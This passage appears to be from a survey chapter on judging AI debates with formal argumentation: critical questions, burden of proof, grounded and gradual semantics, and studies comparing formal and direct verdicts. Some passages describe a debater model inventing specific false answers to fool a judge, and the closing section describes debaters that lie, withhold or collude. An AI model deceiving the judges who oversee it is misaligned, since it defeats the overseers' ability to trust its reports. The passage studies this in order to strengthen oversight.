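She can also see what number a model gave without knowing why. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each described by four attributes. They then fitted a statistical model to the choices to estimate how much weight each attribute carried. It predicted 80.4% of new choices, so the decisions were fairly systematic. But when they asked the language models to score how decisive each attribute was, the highest-scoring attribute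 matched the one that best explained the choice only 61.3% of the time. Asking directly for the most important attribute gave a similar result, 61.0%. The experiment used small models and simple choices, but it suggests that a model's scores only partly reflect what drives its decisions. In ArgLLM the scores do determine the verdict, because the formula uses them, but she still can't see the reasons behind them.

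To contest a number, an overseer also needs some idea of the right one, and she has no obvious way to tell whether the email deserves 0.6 or 0.7. A preference between two records is easier to defend because she can give a reason for it, such as that the log records the exact version of the code and the email was written from memory. The whole verdict still depends on that preference, so it should not come from a model's unexplained impression. In this debate, she can avoid ranking the records by asking Dr Lee which version she reviewed.

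## Testing the surviving arguments with critical questions

Suppose the patch debate had ended after A cited Dr Lee's review (c). Nothing attacks c, so the judge accepts a and the company deploys. But Lee may have reviewed the wrong version, and B may not have found the email or thought to look for it. A judge can look for objections that neither debater has raised by asking *critical questions*, which are standard questions that test arguments of a given type.

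### Schemes and their questions

An *argumentation scheme* is a common pattern of defeasible reasoning, such as relying on an expert. The standard catalogue, *Argumentation Schemes* by Walton, Reed and Macagno (2008), contains some sixty schemes, each with its own critical questions. Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, give the scheme for *argument from expert opinion*:

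- Major premise: source E is an expert in a subject S that includes the proposition P.
- Minor premise: E asserts that P is true.
- Conclusion: P is true.

Logicians used to class many arguments like this as fallacies, but these arguments often provisionally support their conclusions. In argument c, E is Dr Lee, S is software security, and P is the statement that the patched login module has no fault. A needs P because a review is reassuring only if people trust its result.

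| Critical question | Applied to Dr Lee | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is E as an expert? | How many login systems has she reviewed? | the inference |
| Field: is E an expert in the field P belongs to? | Can a security expert tell whether the patch will lock customers out? | the major premise |
| Opinion: what did E assert that implies P? | Which version did she say had no fault? | the minor premise |
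| Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable? | Did she write any of the code she reviewed? | the inference |
| Consistency: does P fit what other experts assert? | Did another reviewer find a fault? | the inference and the conclusion |
| Backup evidence: does E have evidence for the assertion? | Did she read the changed code, or only give an opinion? | the inference |

Godden and Walton derive the critical questions from a general test of whether an argument's premises are acceptable, are relevant to the conclusion, and give sufficient reason to accept it. Each question covers a typical way arguments of one type fail that test.

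Argument d answers the opinion question. If the email is right, Lee said that an earlier version had no fault, which does not imply that the final version has none. A judge who went through the critical questions after c would have asked which version Lee meant, even if B hadn't mentioned the email. If Lee had vouched for the final version without reading it, the same email would instead answer the question about backup evidence and would undercut c.

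Two other schemes are likely to come up in debates between models. One is *argument from analogy*. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of someone who went without sunscreen yesterday, was fine, and concludes that a friend doesn't need it today. The critical questions are whether the weather, the time in the sun and the two people's skin are similar, and whether the speaker has ever needed sunscreen on a day like this one. A's point that the patch ran for a day on a copy of the login service is also an analogy. The judge should ask whether the copy handled as much traffic as the real service, and whether any earlier patch worked on the copy and then failed.

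The other is *practical reasoning*, which argues from a goal to an action. The version in Walton and Godden (2005), *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, has five premises:

- My goal is G.
- As far as I know, I must take at least one of several actions to achieve G.
- I have chosen one of them as acceptable, or as the best.
- As far as I know, nothing unchangeable prevents me from taking it.
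- I would rather achieve G than avoid taking this action.

Some arguments conclude that someone should take an action because it would achieve a goal. The judge can ask whether there are other ways to achieve the goal, whether this action is the best of them, whether it is possible, whether it has bad side effects, and whether it conflicts with other goals. If A argues for deploying the patch tonight to protect accounts from attackers, the judge might ask whether the company could switch off the vulnerable feature until morning. B answers the question about side effects by warning that a faulty patch could lock customers out.

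### Who has to bring evidence

An argument that fits a scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion. On Godden and Walton's account, a critical question suspends that presumption until the arguer answers the question satisfactorily. A brief answer may be enough, and the questioner then has to show what is wrong with it. The presumption can hold even if some critical questions are never asked, but the arguer must be able to answer any that someone asks.

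Walton originally held that a questioner needs no evidence. This raises the same problem as counting every bare denial, because B could ask all six questions about every expert A cites, and each citation would count for nothing until A had answered all six.

Walton and Godden argue that whether someone asking a critical question needs to give evidence depends on how they ask it. B might ask, just for information, whether there is any other way to protect the accounts. A can then reply that it knows of none and invite B to suggest one. But if B's question implies that there is another way, B is making an assertion and has to support it.

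Verheij (2002), in *Dialectical Argumentation with Argumentation Schemes*, distinguishes four kinds of critical question. A question may challenge a premise, point to an exception, state a condition for using the scheme, or point to other arguments about the conclusion. Verheij notes that questions of the first and last kinds can be asked about any argument, so they are not specific to a scheme. An exception, such as the expert having made a mistake, is an argument against using the scheme in this case. The original conclusion fails to follow only if that argument succeeds, so merely suggesting that Lee may have made a mistake would not be enough.

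*Carneades*, a formal model of argument, assigns the burden separately for each premise. Gordon, Prakken and Walton, in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, distinguish ordinary premises, assumptions and exceptions. They also record whether the participants have merely stated a premise, questioned it, accepted it or rejected it. For premises that nobody has accepted or rejected, the rules are:

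| Kind of premise | Before anyone questions it | After someone questions it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | the arguer must support it | the arguer must support it |
| Assumption | it holds | the arguer must support it |
| Exception | it has no effect | it has no effect until the questioner supports it |

In argument c, the ordinary premises are that Lee is an expert in the right field and that she found no fault in the changed module. A judge could treat "she read the code" as an assumption, and "she is biased" and "other experts disagree with her" as exceptions. A would then have to show that Lee read the code if B asked, but a question about bias would have no effect until B gave a reason to think she was biased.

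Someone still has to decide which questions concern assumptions and which concern exceptions. Walton and Godden found no clear-cut way to do this for practical reasoning, because every question corresponds to a premise the arguer has already stated. In an AI debate, it seems sensible to put the burden of proof on whichever side can more easily get the evidence. A cited the review, so A should be able to produce it. But A can hardly prove that no expert disagrees, so B should have to find one who does.

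### Putting the answers into the graph

A satisfactory answer to a critical question does not change the attacks, though an analyst who draws supports may add a support. A damaging answer becomes a new argument that attacks a premise, an inference or a conclusion, and a solver then recomputes the extension. The table shows how different answers would affect the five-argument patch debate, in which d and e attack each other.

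| The judge asks | The answer | New attack | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | – | ∅ |
| Did Lee write any of the code she reviewed? | Yes, part of it (g). | g undercuts c | {b, g} |
| Which version did Lee review? | Lee says it was the final version (h). | h and d rebut each other | ∅ |
| Does the email cover all of Lee's reviews? | No, it dates from before the final version existed (i). | i undercuts d | {a, c, e, i} |

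Argument g defeats c, so b stands and the judge rejects a. The email and the log still contradict each other, but that no longer matters because Lee's review would not be independent whichever version she saw. Asking about her role could therefore spare the overseer a long investigation of the records.

Lee's statement does not change the outcome under the grounded rule, because it and the email contradict each other and the rule does not count how many arguments are on each side. The overseer could rank Lee's statement above the email, with good reason, since Lee knows what she reviewed. If Lee can also explain why the email contradicts her, the judge can reach a verdict without a ranking. So the judge should ask about the conflicting evidence as well as the disputed fact.

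### Choosing what to question and when to stop

A debate with 40 arguments and six questions for each would produce 240 questions. Walton and Godden say that whether to ask a question depends partly on how much the claim matters to the whole dispute. The graph allows a judge to work this out:

1. Compute the verdict, using the burden of proof the overseer set before the debate.
2. Take each accepted or undecided argument in turn, add an imaginary attack on it that nobody can answer, and recompute. Keep the arguments whose failure would change the decision. An argument that has already lost can't change anything by losing again.
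3. Identify the scheme of each argument on the list and cross out any questions the transcript has already answered.
4. Put the remaining questions to the debater who made the argument, and let the other debater reply with evidence.
5. Add the damaging answers to the graph, recompute, and repeat the process for any new arguments that matter.
6. Stop when no open question could change the decision, or at a limit fixed in advance.

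In the version of the patch debate where B adds that the log entry predates the final version (f), the judge accepts b, d and f. If the company deploys only when someone has shown a patch to be safe, the judge should question b and d, because a would be accepted if either failed. If f failed, a would only become undecided and the company would still wait, so questioning f can't change the decision. It could if the company deployed unless someone had shown the patch to be unsafe, because the company would then deploy with a undecided. This method tests one failure at a time, so it can miss cases where the decision would change only if two arguments failed together.

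Godden and Walton doubt that questioning settles a defeasible argument for good, because new information can always defeat it. A judge can settle it only relative to the evidence available. They say that questioning on a particular point ends when one side can't meet its burden. If A can't show that Lee read the code, c has already failed and there is no reason to ask whether she is biased. Answers are also arguments with critical questions of their own, so the procedure needs a limit.

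*TRACE* (2026), a proposed format for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, measures the share of applicable critical questions that have been answered. This helps show which arguments nobody has tested, but it is a poor measure of strength. An argument from expert opinion would score 100% even if five answers supported it and a sixth defeated it.

### How well models recognise schemes

A judge who misidentifies the scheme may ask the wrong questions. Models seem to be fairly good at naming the scheme and worse at telling whether an argument uses it properly. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, tested this with eight types of fallacy. For each fallacious argument, a model wrote a sound argument on the same topic that used the same scheme. For example, if a fallacious appeal to authority cited a talk-show host on climate,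 its sound counterpart would cite a climatologist.

A classifier trained on news comments flagged 58.9% of the sound counterparts as fallacies. Human annotators confirmed that 67 of 72 sampled counterparts were sound, so few of those flags can be correct. The classifier flagged only 16.6% of the benchmark's own non-fallacious comments, very few of which use the same schemes as the fallacies. The researchers also had the model write arguments on the same topics using a different scheme, and the classifier identified the scheme in use 85.9% of the time.

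The researchers also tested three language models without special training, which named the scheme in use about 70% to 87% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 37.6% of the sound counterparts and 24.1% of the ordinary comments, while Qwen3.6-27B flagged both at almost the same rate. When the researchers asked only whether each argument was fallacious, and not for the type of fallacy, all three models flagged the counterparts less often than the ordinary comments. A judge model asked to name the fallacy in argument c might therefore reject it just for citing an expert. Asking the six questions about Lee is probably safer, though Singh and colleagues did not test that.

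People don't always agree on these judgments either. Two annotators sorted 183 items from the non-fallacious classes of four benchmarks into sound arguments that used one of the relevant schemes, other arguments, and text that was not an argument. They agreed on 86.3% of items, with a kappa of 0.74. But agreement on the sound arguments that used a relevant scheme was only 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only three items were in that category in the final labels.

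*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related test in which a model correctly named the type of the first argument in 70% of legal submissions, the last in 60%, and the main one in 50%. The main argument is usually the one a judge most needs to question. Two research assistants agreed on the number of arguments in only one of 50 submissions, because one used coarser units.

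### How well models write critical questions

The lists in the catalogue are templates, so someone has to adapt them to the debate. Calvo Figueras and Agerri built a benchmark for this from 220 passages of real argument, including US election debates, the BBC programme *Moral Maze*, and online comments about airline policies. They collected 4,976 questions, some based on Walton's templates and some written by a model. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and invalid if it could not. The annotators' agreement reached a kappa of 0.54 in the final round of training. They labelled 61% of the questions useful.

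The researchers then asked eleven models for three questions on each of 34 test passages. Each new question received the label of a reference question that asked for the same information, or counted as not useful if there was no match. The researchers matched the questions in three ways, and the method that agreed best with people used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the last column, a higher number means more varied questions.

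| Model | Useful, average of three methods (%) | Useful, matched by Claude (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.7 | 50.3 | 0.17 |
| o4-mini | 54.1 | 50.3 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 52.9 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 53.4 | 51.6 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.6 | 48.5 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 52.0 | 47.2 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 51.4 | 48.7 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1 | 47.7 | 0.29 |
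| Llama 3 8B | 48.2 | 42.3 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 43.5 | 43.9 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 41.8 | 36.2 | 0.31 |

About half the questions from the better models were useful. But when models labelled questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid without any reference questions, no model's agreement with people exceeded a kappa of 0.1. Different prompts, added examples and fine-tuning barely helped. A judge relying on models like these would have no good way to tell the useful questions from the rest.

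*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition between 13 teams on the same data. The best system scored 67.6 out of 100, against 52.9 for the better of two simple baselines. The winning system used GPT-4o to write eight questions, half of them based on the schemes in the passage, and then to choose three. Three of the top four teams used schemes. Two other teams tried schemes but dropped them because they helped too little, and one of these teams found that they made the questions rigid. Another team had two models debate which questions were useful while a third decided, but this worked less well than asking a single model. The debaters lost track of their positions and tried to evaluate all ten candidate questions at once.

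The systems often misunderstood who was arguing for what. When a debate moderator challenged Donald Trump, many systems wrote questions for Trump that supported the moderator's argument instead of testing it, as the task required. When Hillary Clinton discussed a trade agreement in a short passage without naming it, many systems named a specific one with no basis in the text. A judge model could make either mistake if it questions one turn of a debate without seeing the surrounding turns.

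Many of the winning system's useful questions were new and matched no reference, so it scored only 50.0 before people checked the unmatched questions. The public *Critical Questions Generation Leaderboard*, run by the research centre HiTZ, counts unmatched questions as invalid, so it penalises original questions. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But in *CRITICS*, a plan for a science education project, Agerri, Aldabe and colleagues (2026) still call the task "largely unexplored" and its evaluation an open problem.

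### Whether questioning improves verdicts

There is little evidence that critical questions make verdicts more accurate. Calvo Figueras and Agerri cite earlier studies in which such questions helped people recognise fallacious reasoning and helped predict essay grades. They leave testing whether critical questions improve a model's reasoning to future work. None of these studies compares the verdicts of debate judges who ask critical questions with the verdicts of judges who do not.

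The closest experiment tests how well models answer critical questions about their own arguments. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scheme in each model's argument and adapted the critical questions to the dilemma. Each model then answered the questions about its argument, and two judge models scored its defence on whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient.

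In 89.6% of cases, the judges agreed on whether a defence had failed. Kappa is lower, at roughly 0.65, because only 18.2% of defences failed. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two thirds of the failures. GPT-5.4 failed in 1% of cases.

Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only about 2% of defences. More often, the model in a weak defence qualified its claim under questioning. Defences that scored low on giving sufficient reasons used about 13 hedges such as "might" per thousand words, compared with 9 in the others. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring does not distinguish justified qualifications from evasive ones. In a debate, an honest debater who admits that Lee's review may have missed something could therefore score lower than an opponent who makes no concessions.

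The experiment measures how well a model can defend an answer. Because the dilemmas have no agreed answers, it can't show whether the models that defended their answers best were more often right. Henselmans and colleagues also compared the reasoning each model used to reach its answer with the justification it gave afterwards. The two used the same scheme in only 58% to 80% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Some mismatches may be labelling errors, but a judge who questions only the stated argument may never learn the reasons behind the answer.

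### Missing questions and false answers

An argument can pass every question on the list and still be bad because, as Godden and Walton stress, the questions cover only the common ways each type of argument fails. Suppose Dr Lee is a credible, unbiased expert who read the final version carefully, and no other expert disagrees with her. The patch could still fail because the live service uses different settings from the ones she assumed, and none of the six questions covers settings. Hernández (2023), in *Disentangling Critical Questions from Argument Schemes*, goes further and argues that tying critical questions to schemes has harmed research on schemes. A judge can at least add a question that belongs to no scheme, such as what would have to be true for the patch to fail even if the argument is right.

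Models also tend to ask generic questions. Half of those from the two Qwen models in the benchmark followed one of two templates, asking either what evidence the speaker gave for a claim or how the speaker addressed a related matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a similar template about evidence but chose better claims to ask about. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) lists nonspecific questions among the common faults, along with questions that bring in new topics or criticise a position the speaker doesn't hold. If asking a question is enough to suspend an argument, a generic question can suspend a good argument. A judge can reduce this risk by requiring whoever asks a question to identify the premise or inference it tests and state what answer would defeat the argument.

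False answers are harder to deal with. If the judge asks which version Lee reviewed, A can invent a version number, a date and a quotation from her notes. Because the answer is specific, relevant and consistent with the rest of A's case, the judge would mark the question as answered, and c would look stronger than before. The judge should therefore prefer questions whose answers someone can check outside the debate. The overseer can check the version by opening the review log or telephoning Dr Lee, but she has no comparable way to check A's assurance that the review was thorough.

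## Do formal verdicts beat direct judgement?

An overseer can inspect a formal verdict more easily than a direct one, but she also needs to know whether formal verdicts are right more often. In the closest comparison so far, Han and colleagues ran direct judgement and several formal methods on the same 2,186 questions about debates between people.

### A comparison on human debates

Each question gave the text of a debate, with any announcement of the result removed, and a statement about the outcome that was either true or false. Two models judged the statement directly from the debate. One was a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the other was a *decision model*, which returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The table gives accuracy in percent, with two levels of arguments for both graph methods.

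| Collection (questions) | What the model had to predict | Language model | Decision model | ArgLLM | Gradual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change My View (498) | whether a reply changed the original poster's mind | 68.5 | 70.3 | 61.2 | 70.9 |
| DebateArt (94) | whether the side in favour won | 70.2 | 77.7 | 63.8 | 76.6 |
| CEDAR (489) | whether the affirmative side won | 58.3 | 66.5 | 51.7 | 67.9 |
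| IQ2 (105) | whether the side in favour gained more audience support | 59.0 | 60.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| US Supreme Court (500) | whether the petitioner won | 77.0 | 76.6 | 65.2 | 81.0 |
| Wikipedia deletion debates (500) | whether editors chose a given outcome, such as "merge" | 97.4 | 97.8 | 83.6 | 97.8 |
| All (2,186) | | 74.38 | 76.99 | 64.64 | 78.41 |

ArgLLM did worst on every collection. Han and colleagues' gradual method uses the same DF-QuAD formula but builds its graph from the speakers' own positions. It also scores each arrow separately from the argument it comes from, and starts the answer's score at the decision model's probability, whereas ArgLLM starts it at 0.5.

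With only one level of arguments, the gradual method scored 78.32%. Adding the second level, the only one that contains replies to other arguments, produced two more correct verdicts out of 2,186. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that judges of AI debates mostly reached the same verdict without the rebuttals.

Han and colleagues also had the language model judge the generated arguments directly. It scored 73.92% when given only the arguments, 75.39% when also given their credibility scores and which ones the grounded rule accepted, and 75.07% when given the whole graph, all the scores and the decision model's probability. The formula did better than the language model with the same information, so there is some value in computing a verdict instead of asking a model to interpret a graph. But the decision model alone scored 76.99%, so the language model would have done better in the last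 test by copying its answer.

### Where the gain comes from

The gradual method got 31 more questions right than the decision model alone, and 22 of those were Supreme Court cases. But on the Supreme Court cases, the simpler method of asking the language model five times and taking the majority answer scored 83.6%, against 81.0% for the gradual method.

Most of the method's accuracy comes from the direct verdict it starts with. With a neutral start, it scores 74.75%. This is below the decision model alone, and it answers only eight more questions correctly than the language model does when reading the debate directly. When Han and colleagues also merged the scores for arguments and arrows into one, accuracy fell to 72.37%. Merging the scores but starting from the decision model's probability gave 76.72%, slightly worse than using no graph.

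The graph helped most when the decision model was unsure. On the roughly 1,270 questions where the decision model was at least 80% confident, the gradual method corrected 25 errors and introduced 33, a difference small enough that it could be chance. On the other 900 or so, it gained a net 39 correct verdicts, or about four percentage points.

An overseer could therefore reasonably use the graph only for close cases. But she most needs a second opinion when a judge is confident and wrong, and the graph did not help overall in that situation.

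### Winning and being right

In most of these collections, a verdict counts as correct if it names the side that won or persuaded its audience. The Supreme Court and Wikipedia labels record what an official body or a group of editors decided, which is probably closer to the right answer but can still be wrong.

One of Han and colleagues' examples illustrates the problem. In an IQ2 debate on whether competitive sport should accept performance-enhancing drugs, the side in favour gained 19 points of audience support and the side against lost 4. The decision model assigned a probability of only 0.385 to the statement that the side in favour would win. The graph raised this to 0.526, which made the prediction correct. The increase came partly from two generated rebuttals that questioned whether emotional anecdotes would convert undecided voters. Those are sensible points about the audience, but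 they have no bearing on whether sport should accept drugs.

If a dishonest debater wins over its audience, a method scored this way gets credit for siding with that debater. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), a benchmark in which models grade debate speeches, objects instead that picking a winner is a coarse measurement that hides much information. A judge could pick the right winner for a bad reason, and the score would not show it.

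### Questions with known answers

Fact-checking is a better test of truth, though nobody debates the claims. Han and colleagues' other method applies the grounded rule to retrieved evidence. A language model then sees all the evidence, the credibility scores and the list of accepted items, and gives the verdict. These are the results with ten items of evidence per question:

| Collection | Grounded extension kept everything | Language model with the evidence | Grounded method on every question | Grounded method only where it rejected something |
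|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFACT | 73% | 78.2% | 80.3% | 78.4% |
| AVeriTeC | 82% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| DeepFact-Bench | 94% | 83.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

In most cases the grounded rule accepted every item, so its labels could not help the model choose between pieces of evidence. The method in the last column uses the plain language model in those cases, and it beats the plain model on all three collections. However, Han and colleagues added this step after analysing the same results, so the gain may be smaller on new questions.

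The rule can help when evidence conflicts. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline said it had, while the article under it said vomiting had caused a tear. The article had the higher credibility score (0.62 against 0.40), so it attacked the headline, and the model changed its answer from yes to no.

The labels helped only when combined with the credibility scores. On CONFACT, the model scored 78.2% with neither, 78.5% with the scores alone, 76.7% with the labels alone and 80.3% with both. Perhaps a list of accepted evidence helps a model only if the input also indicates why the rest was not accepted.

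Han and colleagues describe two other systems in which a language model decides with guidance from a grounded extension. *ArgCheck* ranks sources by priority, and *LLM-ASPIC+* extracts preferences between rules from the text. In all these systems, an overseer can check how the rule sorted the evidence, but the final verdict is still partly a direct judgement.

ArgLLM uses the formula to reach its verdict. Freedman and colleagues tested it on claims about common misconceptions, multi-step general knowledge and medical exam questions, across 22 combinations of model and dataset. The simplest version, with one argument for the claim and one against, was less accurate than asking the model directly in 21 of the 22 when the claim's score started at a neutral 0.5. On the medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly and 74% when the verdict was calculated from the argument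 graph.

This is not very surprising. The method produces one argument on each side whether the claim is true or false, and a capable model can write a plausible argument for either side. The verdict then depends entirely on how well the model scores the two arguments.

Setting the claim's starting score to the model's own confidence brought GPT-4o's accuracy back to 83%, but that confidence alone gave 82%. Across the 22 combinations, adding the two arguments to the model's confidence raised accuracy in ten, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in six. Accuracy never changed by more than four points.

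### Training the scores

More elaborate ways of getting the scores from an untrained model don't seem to help. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* that simply prompting for a score worked better than considerably more complex methods.

Training does help. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score arguments so that the final verdicts were correct. They ran each claim's arguments through DF-QuAD, compared the claim's final strength with a target (1 if true, 0 if false, 0.5 if uncertain), and adjusted the scorer to reduce the error. Every claim started at 0.5, so its final strength depended on the arguments and not on a direct verdict. All the methods below use Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Guessing would score about 33%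 on either set.

| Method | Balanced set of 750 claims | AVeriTeC, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled claims | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Direct answer, trained by reinforcement | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Graph, every argument scored 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
| Graph, model's own scores | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Graph, trained scores | 67.7% | 46.0% |

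The trained scorer raised the graph method's accuracy from well below that of direct judgement to about the same level. The graph method then did better than the best direct method on the first set and worse on the second. An overseer who values being able to trace a verdict might prefer the graph method even if it is only equally accurate.

However, the training may not have taught the scorer to recognise good arguments. Freedman and colleagues also gave it sets of arguments written in descending order of quality. The untrained model's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with that order, while the trained scorer's had only 0.71. A version that they also trained to follow the order reached 0.92, but its accuracy on the first set was just 58.4%. The scorer receives the claim with each argument, so it could learn to judge whether the claim is true and give high scores to whichever side agrees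 with that judgement.

### Several experts with different answers

*ARGORA* comes closer to a debate. Three copies of a model each answer a question, then support or attack one another's reasoning. A coordinating model scores the arguments, DF-QuAD computes the strength of each answer, and the strongest answer wins.

The experiments used GPT-4o mini on seven benchmarks with known answers. The four direct baselines used two prompts, each with either a single answer or a majority vote of three. ARGORA scored higher than the best baseline for each benchmark on four of the seven, tied on one, and scored about one point lower on two. Its largest gain was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where it scored 88.2% and the best baseline scored 82.6%.

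The voting baselines were probably weak. All the experiments ran at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a vote of three can add little. ARGORA also used extra model calls to write and score the arguments, while the baselines did not.

The cases where the experts disagreed are a better sign. Compared with taking the answer that had the highest initial score, applying the formula corrected more answers than it made wrong on six of the seven benchmarks. On the seventh, which asks where people in a story would look for an object, it made slightly more answers wrong than it corrected. ARGORA can also let a separate judge model override the graph, but with DF-QuAD this never changed accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

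The experts in ARGORA all try to answer correctly. None of them has to defend an answer it believes is false, so these results may not carry over to a debate in which one side tries to mislead the judge.

### Whether judges agree with one another

A formal rule might make verdicts depend less on which model is judging, even if it doesn't make them more accurate. Misra and colleagues tested this with GRASP, their method for ranking the arguments in a debate.

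A judge model first reads the arguments in pairs and scores, from 0 to 1, how strongly argument *i* attacks argument *j*. Call that score W(i, j). GRASP then works out how far each argument *k* defends *j* by attacking its attackers:

D(k, j) = the sum over all *i* of W(k, i) × W(i, j)

Every argument starts with a strength s of 1. GRASP repeatedly computes a target for each argument and moves its strength most of the way there:

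- target(j) = (1 + β × the sum of D(k, j)s(k)) / (1 + α × the sum of W(i, j)s(i))
- new s(j) = (1 − γ) × old s(j) + γ × target(j)

Strong attackers increase the denominator and strong defenders increase the numerator. The main experiments used α = 1, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.9. Misra and colleagues prove that the strengths settle if α and β are small enough, but with even one attack at full strength, the proof requires α to be at most 0.25. They have no proof for larger values, though the strengths settled in all their synthetic test graphs.

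Five models wrote 7,000 arguments for 300 debates on 50 motions. Six other models acted as judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 Chat and Gemini 3 Flash. Each judge ranked the arguments directly and also scored the argument pairs for GRASP. The researchers measured agreement between judges with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

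| Method | τ, arguments written separately | τ, debates in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Direct ranking, with GRASP's criterion explained | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| GRASP | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Two judges put about 66% of pairs in the same order when ranking directly and about 81% when using GRASP. Explaining the criterion to the judges did not produce the same agreement as computing it. In one debate about police searches, judges ranking directly placed the same argument anywhere from 5th to 20th out of 20, while GRASP ranked it first for five judges and second for the sixth. Agreement about the best arguments improved less, with two judges' top threes overlapping by about 40% under direct ranking and 50% under GRASP.

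### Why agreement is not accuracy

Judges can agree on a rule's results even if the rule has little to do with the truth. An argument's content affects its GRASP rank only through the pair scores. The correlation between an argument's rank and the total strength of the attacks on it was about −0.96, so GRASP mainly ranks highly the arguments that little else in the debate contradicts.

An argument can achieve that if its claim is modest. On a motion to give young people's votes more weight, one argument was that secure blockchain voting could handle votes of different weights. GRASP ranked it in the top three out of 40 for all six judges. When the judges ranked the arguments directly, they disagreed about where it belonged, but none put it higher than 17th. The lower rankings were reasonable, since showing that a voting system is feasible gives no reason to want it.

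Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a study of models that judge debates backed by retrieved evidence, reports that leading models often agreed strongly, partly because some came from the same family. Accuracy estimates based on their consensus did not reliably match the official scores. The largest gap was on Quality, the conversational rule that speakers should say only what they have good reason to believe.

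Misra and colleagues also tested whether GRASP measures persuasion. In 5,717 online debates where people had voted for the more convincing side, GRASP picked that side 49.3% of the time. They take this as evidence that it measures something other than persuasion, although a different, older model supplied the attack scores for this test. A measure that ignores persuasion might be useful to an overseer if it tracked the truth instead, but they did not test whether GRASP does.

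### Structural sufficiency

GRASP is meant to measure *structural sufficiency*. An argument is structurally sufficient if each of its attackers is itself attacked by something in the graph. The four-argument patch debate, before A mentions the review log, is a simple test of this definition. The GRASP scores below assume that every attack has full strength and use the settings from the main experiments.

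| Argument | Attacker | Structurally sufficient? | Grounded rule | GRASP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d: Lee reviewed an earlier version | none | yes | accepts | 1.00 |
| c: Lee found no fault | d | no | rejects | 0.50 |
| b: the tests miss the login module | c | yes | accepts | 1.07 |
| a: the patch is safe | b | yes | rejects | 0.63 |

Structural sufficiency checks that a reply exists, but not whether the reply survives. Argument a passes this test because c attacks b, which attacks a. Under the grounded rule, a fails because d has defeated c, so c can't defend a. Argument b also passes the structural test, so a judge who relied on this test would accept two conflicting arguments.

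Once A cites the log, every argument in the debate has an attacker, including the attackers themselves. All five arguments therefore pass, while the grounded rule accepts none of them. Most real graphs drawn this way would probably give the same useless result. In one debate that Misra and colleagues examined closely, the six judges gave a positive attack score to between half and nearly all of the possible pairs.

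The numerical scores are better because they rank b above a. But they also rank b above d, which is odd because nobody has attacked d. The order of a and b also depends on the strength the judge model assigns to d's attack on c. If it assigns 0.3, a rises to 0.88 and b falls to 0.67. The order flips at a strength of about 0.5, so two judges who read the email slightly differently could reach opposite conclusions about the patch.

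### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared the verdicts of a formal semantics with direct judgement on AI debates that have assigned sides and known true answers. Han and colleagues used real debates but mostly scored who won. Freedman and colleagues had true answers but no debaters, and ARGORA's experts have no assigned sides. Sanayei and colleagues compared models' rankings with those from a formula, not with true answers.

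The material for such an experiment already exists. Khan, Kenton and others have run AI debates on questions with known answers, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) adds debates about Covid and climate claims, which model judges decided directly. Researchers could turn these transcripts into graphs, apply the grounded rule, and count how often it gives the true answer.

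Researchers comparing formal verdicts with direct judgement would need people to draw some of the graphs, so that they could tell whether an error came from the rule or the graph. They would also need to vary which side speaks last. In a simple chain of replies, the grounded rule always accepts the final one, so it would be wrong every time if the dishonest debater always spoke last.

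## Debaters who withhold, invent or collude

A formal rule can evaluate only the arguments the debaters put forward, and each debater chooses its arguments to win. In *Truth, Lies and BS*, Caminada distinguishes three ways of arguing dishonestly. A speaker may lie by stating something they know to be untrue. They may assert something without knowing whether it is true, which he calls "bullshit", following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Or they may deceive by telling only part of the truth, so that the listener draws a wrong conclusion.

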